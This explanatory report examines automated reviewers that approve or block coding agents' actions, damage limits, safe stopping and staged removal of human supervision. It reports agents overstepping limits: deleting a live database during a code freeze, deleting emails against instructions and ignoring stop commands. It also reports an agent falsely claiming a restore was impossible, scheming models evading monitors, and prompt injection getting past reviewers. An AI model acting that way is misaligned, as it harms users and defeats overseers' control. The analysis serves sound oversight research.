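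Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents that prompted the design. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to help but did more than the user intended. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly for such overreach and for honest mistakes, although it should also block an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

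### One command on its way through auto mode

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete all those that match a pattern. The command then goes through the following steps:

1. The software compares it with the user's own rules. A "deny" rule stops a command, an "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the command run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands. Here no rule applies.
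2. Reading files and editing most files inside the project need no further check, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. Deleting branches from a server does not qualify.
3. An AI model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning about it. Its instructions are to block when in doubt, so it flags the command. Most actions pass this filter and run immediately.
4. The model gets the same material again and now reasons about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the deletion is irreversible, so the model blocks the command.
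5. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to delete.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't sway the reviewer with a persuasive explanation, as happened with people in earlier experiments. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly either. When Anthropic included the agent's text and the results of its commands, the reviewer became worse at handling overreach. But without them, if the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

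### What happens after repeated blocks

A single false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so it doesn't end a long task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. It resumes once the user approves the action.

In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run at this point because nobody was present to answer. By September, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. That suits a user who wants the job finished by morning. However, Anthropic had described the original limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want, and in an unattended run the limit no longer stops the agent.

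### The price of fewer false alarms

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check examines only what the filter has flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. It can release harmless actions that the filter stopped, but it can also release harmful ones. Adding it can therefore only lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate, and its usefulness depends on how much it changes each.

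In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, the filter alone would stop about nine harmful actions and 850 harmless ones. With both stages, auto mode would stop about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore let through about one more harmful action a day but avoid about 810 false alarms. This seems a reasonable trade for ordinary programming, because people who face hundreds of needless blocks are likely to switch the checks off. A bank changing its live payment system might accept the extra false alarms to stop one more harmful action.

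The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and software might find those harder to recognise too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

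### Results from real sessions and commissioned tests

In August, Anthropic added figures from real use. A model graded any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

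Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may not be due to auto mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm whoever reviewed them. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flagged. If it flagged more trivial cases in auto mode, the share of flagged cases with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

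Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on those of Apollo's attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught.

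Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models running without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the researcher Rehberger later succeeded in most of a handful of attempts, too few to give a reliable rate but enough to show that prompt injection can succeed in auto mode.

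Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review checks only its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

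OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, shows several differences from auto mode:

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the reviewer receives | Mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
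| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session; unattended runs continue | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overreaching actions missed in the company's own tests | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This figure shows that Auto-review rarely obstructs users, but it isn't evidence of safety, because users approve almost everything.

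Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that OpenAI's own testers had misled it into approving commands. They add that it does not protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

### What independent researchers found

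*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode, carried out soon after its release. The evaluation used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. These led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode lets through unchecked. Even among the actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the harmless ones.

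Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests and most real requests are clearer. But people do give agents vague instructions, and an error rate averaged over ordinary work would not show how badly the reviewer handles those instructions.

A later comparison suggests that reviewers also fail because they judge a command by its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 682 tasks that could easily lead to harm, such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no reviewer and 14.8% with auto mode. They built their own reviewer, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives that record to a second model. If the model objects, the software undoes the command. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks.

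Some of that difference is due to the software around the agent. In a closer comparison, Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with Caper, and the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a program that destroys a protected file, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper.

Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless twin with an identical command. When a model had to predict what the command would do, it prevented most of the harm but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it had a record of what the command had actually done, it blocked 1.0% of them, so greater caution would not have achieved the same result. Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a sent message, so it has to keep the network switched off or tightly controlled.

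Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so their figures are better evidence about its design than about the product Anthropic sells. They were also comparing their own invention with competing ones. They left out Auto-review because most of the harms in their tasks would occur inside Codex's sandbox and never reach the reviewer. In the Trajectory Labs test, an outside evaluation that a competitor paid for, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and the sandbox on, compared with 19.03% with both off.

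### Can one model catch another's mistakes?

An automated reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, in which case the second check adds little. Anthropic uses a Claude model to review Claude, and OpenAI uses one of its own models to review Codex. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models can favour outputs like their own.

One reply is that the agent tends to treat a restriction as an obstacle because it is trying to finish the task, and the reviewer isn't. Anthropic also hides the agent's reasoning from the reviewer, which removes one way for the agent's errors to spread to it. People have this problem too, since the paid testers missed nearly all the commands that auto mode missed.

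Using a reviewer from another company might help, but when the Singapore Management University team behind Caper tried this, auto mode still let through a lot of harm. Missing information about what a command does was probably a bigger problem there than similarity between the models. Developers can supply that information, as Caper does.

These replies are less convincing if the model deliberately conceals its aims. A reviewer that judges actions can still block a plainly destructive command, whatever the agent's motive. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a reviewer that can monitor today's agents may not be able to monitor later ones.

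### Only the user knows what the user meant

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user wanted, which cannot be determined from the command alone. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the reviewer does not treat a request to "clean up the repo" as permission to force-push, but does treat "force-push this branch" as permission. The reviewer blocks a few actions, such as sending private data to outsiders, whatever the user says.

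This rule protects users from what an agent does on its own initiative, but does little to protect them from their own mistakes. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that when the instruction came from the user, auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented. A careful colleague would sometimes ask the user to confirm such an instruction.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists authorisation among the open questions for developers of such reviewers, particularly for tasks that run for hours or days. A user who approves a general goal hasn't necessarily agreed to every step the agent takes towards it days later. The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", but it loses a limit if Claude Code removes the message that stated it when condensing a long session.

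Users can avoid this by writing a permanent "ask" rule, which always brings up an approval prompt for the actions it names. This seems the best use of a person's attention, because software can work out what a command would do better than a tired programmer can, but only the person can decide whether they want it done. The user still has to foresee which actions will need a prompt.

### Who does the measuring, and what counts as good enough

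Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic announced its August results together with its decision to make auto mode the default, and reported that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. A company with that much to gain might choose tests its product does well on, even unintentionally.

To its credit, Anthropic published the 17% miss rate, explained why the misses happen, and let Apollo keep some attacks secret. Independent researchers have also been able to test auto mode, but they chose difficult tasks, so their much worse figures don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a random sample of real sessions, which only the companies can currently access. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but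 wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

Willison also notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. It compares well with the paid testers, but they are a low standard. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It would be more convenient for someone who catches 90% of harmful actions, but it would not make them safer.

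The defence is that few people review that carefully. It makes sense to compare a safeguard with what people actually do, and many users had turned permission checks off altogether. For them, even a reviewer that misses 17% is a large improvement.

That comparison has to include how much work people give the agent. If auto mode misses 11% of harmful actions and a person misses 86.4%, as the paid testers did, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many harmful actions to do the same total damage. That is a wide margin for a programmer who stays at the desk, but a narrower one for a company that replaces one supervised session with several agents running all night, when nobody will be there to notice what the reviewer misses.

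## Limiting the damage and stopping safely

Developers can limit the damage from harmful actions that an automated reviewer misses. In the formula for residual harm, such a limit lowers h, the average harm of a harmful action, or N, the number of actions. Cutting h by 90% prevents as much harm as a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions, and the limit works just as well when nobody is awake to supervise.

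### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files, networks and accounts the agent can reach | Damage to anything inside the sandbox |
| Narrow permissions | What the agent can do with each resource, such as reading a database without deleting from it | Misuse of the permissions the task requires |
| Spending and rate caps | The loss in any one period | A single serious action, and losses that build up over many periods |
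| Delayed execution | Harm from errors that someone cancels during the delay | Errors that nobody looks for in time |
| Snapshots | Loss of data, because the user can restore an earlier copy | Effects outside the copied system, and the time lost before the user restores it |

Caps and delays have to suit how long the agent runs alone. An agent with a payment card limited to $50 a day can waste only $50 overnight, but it can waste $1,500 in a month if nobody reads the statement. A 30-minute delay on outgoing email helps a user at a desk, but if the agent works from midnight to six, its messages have to wait until morning.

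None of these limits can recall a sent message or make a leaked password secret again. The user can change the password, but can't take back data that someone has already used it to copy. Developers therefore have to block such actions in advance or hold them until a person approves them, but they can let an agent edit files freely if a snapshot can reverse the edits.

Most of the reported damage from coding agents is of a kind that can be undone. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks. Of these, 83% involved agents overwriting or deleting files, and 17% involved leaked secrets. Yet in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. Many programmers rely on Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, but it doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. It also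 keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete.

A limit works only if the agent can't get round it. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, rules on an agent's built-in tools did not apply to its shell commands, so an agent that could not open a file with a built-in tool could often open it with a shell command. Blocking the usual delete command doesn't help much, because a line of Python can delete the same file. It is safer to restrict the resource itself, for example by giving the agent a database account that can't delete anything.

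Tight limits also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked tests and builds. The software then prompted users to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated prompts led people to switch the sandbox off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

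### Which limits would have prevented three known incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The project was under a code freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, which the agent could disregard. An agent developing software doesn't need permission to delete live data, and withholding that permission would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

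Replit also had a way to undo the damage. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback worked. Users need a restore function they can find and operate without asking the agent.

The second incident took place in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer's role had broader permissions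 than expected.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage, which is a good reason to narrow the role whichever account of the cause is correct. A snapshot might have shortened the outage, but customers would still have lost service until the system was restored. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This adds a second human approval, so its value depends on how carefully the reviewer checks.

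In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her mailbox. She had told it to suggest which messages to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without asking. Goldman (2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* explains that the agent lost the instruction when the software condensed a long session. The stop commands Yue sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

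OpenClaw could not have deleted Yue's emails if it had only had permission to label them. If its task had required deleting emails, a cap of 20 deletions an hour would have given Yue time to reach the computer. Her commands to stop probably failed because they were just more messages for the agent to interpret. A reliable off switch has to work regardless of what the agent does, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox.

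Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that the three incidents have a common cause: people authorise a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm comes from their combined outcome. This fits the mailbox incident well, because deleting one message is harmless but deleting thousands is not. A rate cap is a crude way to limit the combined effect. The argument fits the other two incidents less well, because deleting a live database or a cloud environment is easy to recognise as dangerous, and ordinary permissions could have blocked it.

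### A file system that can undo an agent's work

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which puts undo and permissions underneath the agent, where its choice of command makes no difference. It works as follows:

1. The agent's changes go into a staging area. The agent sees the changed files, but the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
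3. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses the command when it tries to open a protected file and asks the user. If nobody answers in time, it refuses access.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

If a tampered package tries to read the user's login key during `cargo build`, for example, the user gets a question about that file.

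Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS by giving Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and left the changes in place in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. The original files were still safe in all 11 tasks because YoloFS makes no change permanent until the user accepts it.

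With so few tasks, the share the agent corrects by itself could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 90%. The projects were also tiny (10 to 41 lines of code), so a deleted file stood out. In a separate speed test on the Linux kernel, the final set of changes included more than 100,000 files. That list is too long for a user to check by hand, so they would need software to pick out the suspicious entries.

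YoloFS didn't make ordinary work harder. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and users had to make 0.4 decisions per task instead of 0.9. Users of OpenAI's Codex, with its sandbox, also had to make 0.4 decisions per task.

This design suits unattended work because a person can review the work the next morning, before any errors take effect. But YoloFS protects only files, and the three incidents involved a database, a cloud service and a mailbox, so it would probably not have prevented any of them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could offer the same functions. A database can do so fairly easily, but an email service can only hold a message back before sending it, not retrieve it once it has been delivered.

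### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Limits reduce the damage an agent does while it is running, but developers also have to plan for when it can't safely continue. A fail-safe system enters a harmless state after a fault, usually by stopping. A train's air brakes, for example, come on if the pipe that feeds them loses pressure. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function, perhaps less well. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so it carries several flight computers and can keep flying if some fail.

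Fail-safe design is usually cheaper because it needs a reliable way to stop but no spare system to carry on the work. It is enough for many software agents, since a half-written report can wait until morning. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records can leave both the old and the new database incomplete. The developer can prevent this by making the move a single transaction, which either finishes or leaves everything as it was.

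### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can enter its fallback state only if something detects that it should. One method is abstention, in which the system refuses to answer or act when its confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold reduces errors but also reduces coverage, the share of cases the system handles.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 medical images. It is at least 95% confident in 500 of its answers and gets five of those wrong. It is between 80% and 95% confident in another 300 and gets 24 wrong. It gets 60 of the remaining 200 wrong.

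| Threshold | Images answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 89 | 8.9% |
| 80% | 800 | 80% | 29 | 3.6% |
| 95% | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents 24 wrong answers but withholds 276 right ones. A specialist would need 25 hours to read the 500 images the model leaves unanswered, at three minutes per image. In a clinic without a specialist, those patients get no answer, so the clinic has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer.

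The table also applies only if new images resemble the ones on which the developers measured the errors. A model's confidence reflects how well a case fits patterns in its training data, and an unfamiliar case can fit the wrong pattern very well. A simple classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its confidence between the two when given a picture of a fox, and it may assign 97% to "dog".

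Suppose the clinic buys a new scanner, which produces another 100 images of a kind new to the model. The model is at least 95% confident about 60 of them but gets 24 of those 60 wrong. It now makes 29 errors in 560 answers, so the error rate is 5.2% instead of 1.0%, and the confidence scores don't reveal the change. Developers can add a separate test for unfamiliar images, but they have to tune that test on examples too, and it may miss a kind of image that nobody anticipated.

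Coding agents often don't recognise their own failures either. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded to harm it had caused, it carried on as if nothing had happened. The true share is probably lower, since people rarely report near misses. Even so, an agent that erases a file and then reports success won't stop itself before the next step.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

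The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts. A complex controller does the work well but is too complicated to verify. A simple controller does less, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe within known conditions. A separate monitor, rather than the complex controller itself, switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover.

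Consider a delivery robot whose simple controller does nothing except brake. If the robot travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at rate a, it needs this much room to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

A robot moving at 4 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, travels 2 + 4 = 6 metres before it stops. The monitor therefore has to hand over while an obstacle in the robot's path is still at least 6 metres away. Because it must act this early, it will sometimes interrupt a complex controller that was about to steer round the obstacle.

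With this design, engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. But the monitor needs correct information, and if the robot's sensors miss the obstacle, neither controller will brake. Engineers also have to be able to describe the dangerous states precisely.

Similarly, a monitor could suspend a software agent and restore the last snapshot if more than 1% of a database's records disappeared within an hour. Such a rule is easy to write for missing records, but no one can write an equally precise one for an email that misleads a customer. Automated reviewers of an agent's actions can make that kind of judgement, but they are complex models themselves, so they can't provide the guarantee that Simplex gets from a verified monitor.

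### When stopping is dangerous

In SAE International's standard for driving automation, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 4 car has to reach this state without human help, by pulling off the road or, if it can't, stopping in its lane.

A car that stops in a live lane is still in danger and endangers others. Both of the fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 involved a car hitting a stationary vehicle on a highway, and a driverless car that stops in a lane creates the same hazard. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to keep driving for perhaps half a minute after the fault. Its steering, brakes, power and sensors must keep working until it has stopped safely, which engineers call being fail-operational.

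Some medical devices can't simply stop either. An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the pump stopped whenever it lost the sensor's signal, a patient with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within hours. Such pumps generally return to a preset rate instead, which is less precise but still supplies insulin. This resembles Simplex, in which a simple, well-understood method takes over from a more capable one.

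An AI system that gives advice is hard to make safe just by stopping or restricting it. If a chatbot ends the conversation when someone describes taking an overdose, it avoids giving bad advice but leaves the person alone. A restricted list of drugs can stop an AI system from prescribing something dangerous, but it doesn't help a patient who needs treatment immediately. The chatbot needs a fallback, such as connecting the person to emergency services and showing first-aid instructions that clinicians have approved in advance. If no emergency service answers, the person has only the instructions, which may not be enough.

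### Escalation when many systems need help at once

Many systems stop and ask a person for help when they can't continue. This can work well when the requests are few and can wait. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes Duplex, a Google system that telephoned restaurants to book tables and could signal a human operator when it got stuck. In 2019, a person started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so people handled at least part of about 36% of the calls. That is a lot of help for an automated service, but a delayed restaurant booking does little harm.

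Waymo's driverless taxis also request help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

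SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the state regulator, gives the scale of the problem. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or about two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to move it. The delays still mattered:

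- A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold at least eight minutes later.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that its records probably miss some incidents. It was also asking for stricter rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm. But a 40-minute delay to an ambulance is serious even if the total effect is uncertain.

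Each car acted sensibly by stopping when it was unsure, but all of them became unsure for the same reason on the same evening. When cars get stuck independently, their requests for help are spread out, so a company can staff its help desk for the average number of requests. In a power cut, many cars need help at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If 829 cars asked for help at once and each request took a minute, the 70 operators would need about 12 minutes to answer them all. By then, many of the first cars would have reached another dark signal and asked again.

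Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis also blocked others, so remote workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard when the system handles each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports him. Firefighters were sent to the substation at 2:18 p.m., but Waymo didn't suspend service until 5:55 p.m. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager testified that the cars coped fairly well at first and that requests to remote staff built up by evening. The company could have stopped accepting new trips when the queue reached a set length, before those staff were overwhelmed.

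In a regional outage, Waymo can now tell its whole fleet how to treat dark signals, so the cars don't need to request confirmation (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This deals with the cause of the backlog better than hiring a few more operators would. It also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so the company needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without it. The 7,000 crossings are a good start, but remote workers may have confirmed some of them.

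A similar fix may not exist for the next emergency. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car without a connection can't ask for help or receive new instructions. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars could stop on the routes that ambulances need. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a hotline that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. The hotline helps a crew stuck behind a car, but it doesn't shorten the queue of cars waiting for instructions.

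Software agents can overload their supervisors in the same way. If a company runs 500 agents overnight and a shared password expires, all 500 may call the one engineer on duty. This does little harm if the agents can wait and one fix works for all of them. But if one of the calls is about a different, urgent problem, the engineer may not find it until morning.

### Tasks for which limits and safe stopping are enough

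These designs can take the place of constant supervision when a task has all of the following properties:

- Someone can reverse the worst likely error, or a cap keeps the loss acceptable for as long as the system runs alone.
- Software can enforce the limits without interpreting what an action means, because they concern things like files, amounts of money or numbers of messages.
- Something other than the system's own confidence can detect serious trouble in time, unless the limits already make undetected errors tolerable.
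- Stopping does no serious harm for as long as help could take to arrive, including on a day when many systems need it.

An agent working overnight on a copy of a company's code can meet these conditions if it has no access to live systems or secrets and a person accepts the changes later. An agent sorting a mailbox can meet them if it may label messages and write drafts but not send or delete anything. If it can send email, it fails the first condition, because one message to the wrong person may do lasting damage.

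Some AI tools cannot rely on damage limits and safe stopping. A driverless taxi's collision is irreversible, and stopping the taxi can block an ambulance. When a chatbot advises patients who have no doctor, its worst error is wrong advice that sounds ordinary, and no cap or permission can distinguish that from good advice. For such tasks, safety depends mostly on how often the system is right.

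## What must be shown before the supervisor is removed

When a tool's safety depends on its accuracy, somebody has to measure that accuracy before the supervisor leaves. One method is to remove supervision in stages, with people reviewing all of the tool's work at first and less of it as good results accumulate.

Utah is trying this in a pilot, launched in January 2026, in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of medicines that pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment,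 change a dose or renew controlled substances.

### How Utah plans to withdraw the doctor

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides had signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
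2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ on the first threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much stricter test than 250 patients in total. The list has about 190 drugs, so if each of the 250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would see fewer than two patients per drug on average. They might see no patients for some of the less common drugs.

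The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises that the second phase won't begin until the AI shows "consistent safety", which leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent.

Utah was more specific in a later pilot with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops", cases where a patient should not get the drug. Setting these requirements in advance makes them harder to relax later, when the people involved want the pilot to succeed.

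### The first results and the objections

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

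When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had accepted. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% pass mark if only the first physician's agreement counted, but would meet it if either physician's did, so a pass mark also has to specify whose agreement counts.

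Physicians don't always agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good sign, but the reviewers were the company's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

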